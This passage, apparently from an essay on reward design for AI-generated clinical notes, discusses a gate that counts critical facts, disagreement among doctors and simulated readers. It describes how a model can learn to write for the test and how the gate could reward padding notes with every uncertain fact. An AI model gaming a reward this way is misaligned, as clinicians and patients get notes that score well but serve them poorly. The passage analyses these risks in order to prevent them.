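Note A comes first, and Note B, which is safe but slow to read, comes ahead of the dangerous Note C. FORK had placed Note C slightly above Note A. The new ranking also holds when graders misjudge what is necessary, as they often do. Even if the grader accepted all forty sentences in Note B, the note would score only 0.69.

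A stricter version would reward good order by counting critical items only if they appeared within the first M sentences. Note B would then fail the gate because it doesn't mention the blood thinner until sentence 23. Nobody has trained a model on either version, so the table shows what the reward favours but not what a model would learn.

### What could go wrong

Doctors may disagree about which items are critical, as they do about a patient's main diagnosis. A developer could apply the gate only to facts that five doctors all mark independently. If only three mark the patient's brief irregular heartbeat, a sentence about it can still count as necessary, but a note that omits it wouldn't fail. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of criteria, but they were reviewing a finished list, and it is easier to accept a fact somebody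 else has listed than to pick the same one out of a chart. If the five doctors' lists hardly overlapped, the gate would cover almost nothing.

Readers also need different things. The surgeon who needs to know about the unusual artery in the patient's chest isn't the reader named in the reward. A hospital could quickly generate a second summary with a different reader, task and critical list, but somebody has to work out what each reader needs. Horvitz and Barry worried about this effort, even though they found that experienced trainers could model a novice engineer by removing distinctions from an expert's model. A reader nobody planned for will still have to open the chart.

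A model playing the reader won't get tired or run out of time. In Liu and colleagues' test, even the most damaging AI summaries reduced the overlap with clinicians' own accounts by only about one percentage point when they filled half the record. A model would probably find the blood thinner in Note B every time. The tester therefore has to impose the reader's limits, for example by cutting the document off at a random sentence. A reader who stopped at a random point in Note B would miss the blood thinner 55% of the time. Deciding where to cut would take studies of when real doctors stop reading.

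A model can also learn to write for the test. If every question is about blood thinners and pending cultures, training will favour notes that answer those questions and leave out the nodule. The safest source of questions is probably what happened next to real patients, such as the sore knee, the dizzy spell and the operation. Keeping some kinds of question out of training would test whether the notes are useful more generally. A separate comparison with the chart would catch invented answers.

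The most serious problem is that the gate could bring back defensive over-inclusion. Suppose a model has written Note A and can't tell whether the irregular heartbeat is on the critical list. If it is, leaving it out lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.40. If it is unnecessary, including it lowers the score only from 0.94 to 0.89. The model should therefore include the heartbeat whenever the chance that it is critical is above about 8%.

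That caution is sensible for a single fact. But if the chart contains thirty facts, each with a 10% chance of being critical, a note that left them all out would have only a 4% chance of passing the gate. The model would therefore do better to include all thirty, despite the budget. TSC's managers had a similar reason to overload their shareholders with trivial information.

The U.S. Supreme Court's answer works here too. The critical list should contain only facts that *would* change what a reasonable family doctor does, not everything that might. Reducing the model's uncertainty about what is on the list also helps. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model scored three times as high when it could see the checklist. Telling a model who the reader is and what the task is gives it some of the same guidance without giving away the answers, and a hospital could supply that information for every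 patient, which it couldn't do with the checklist.
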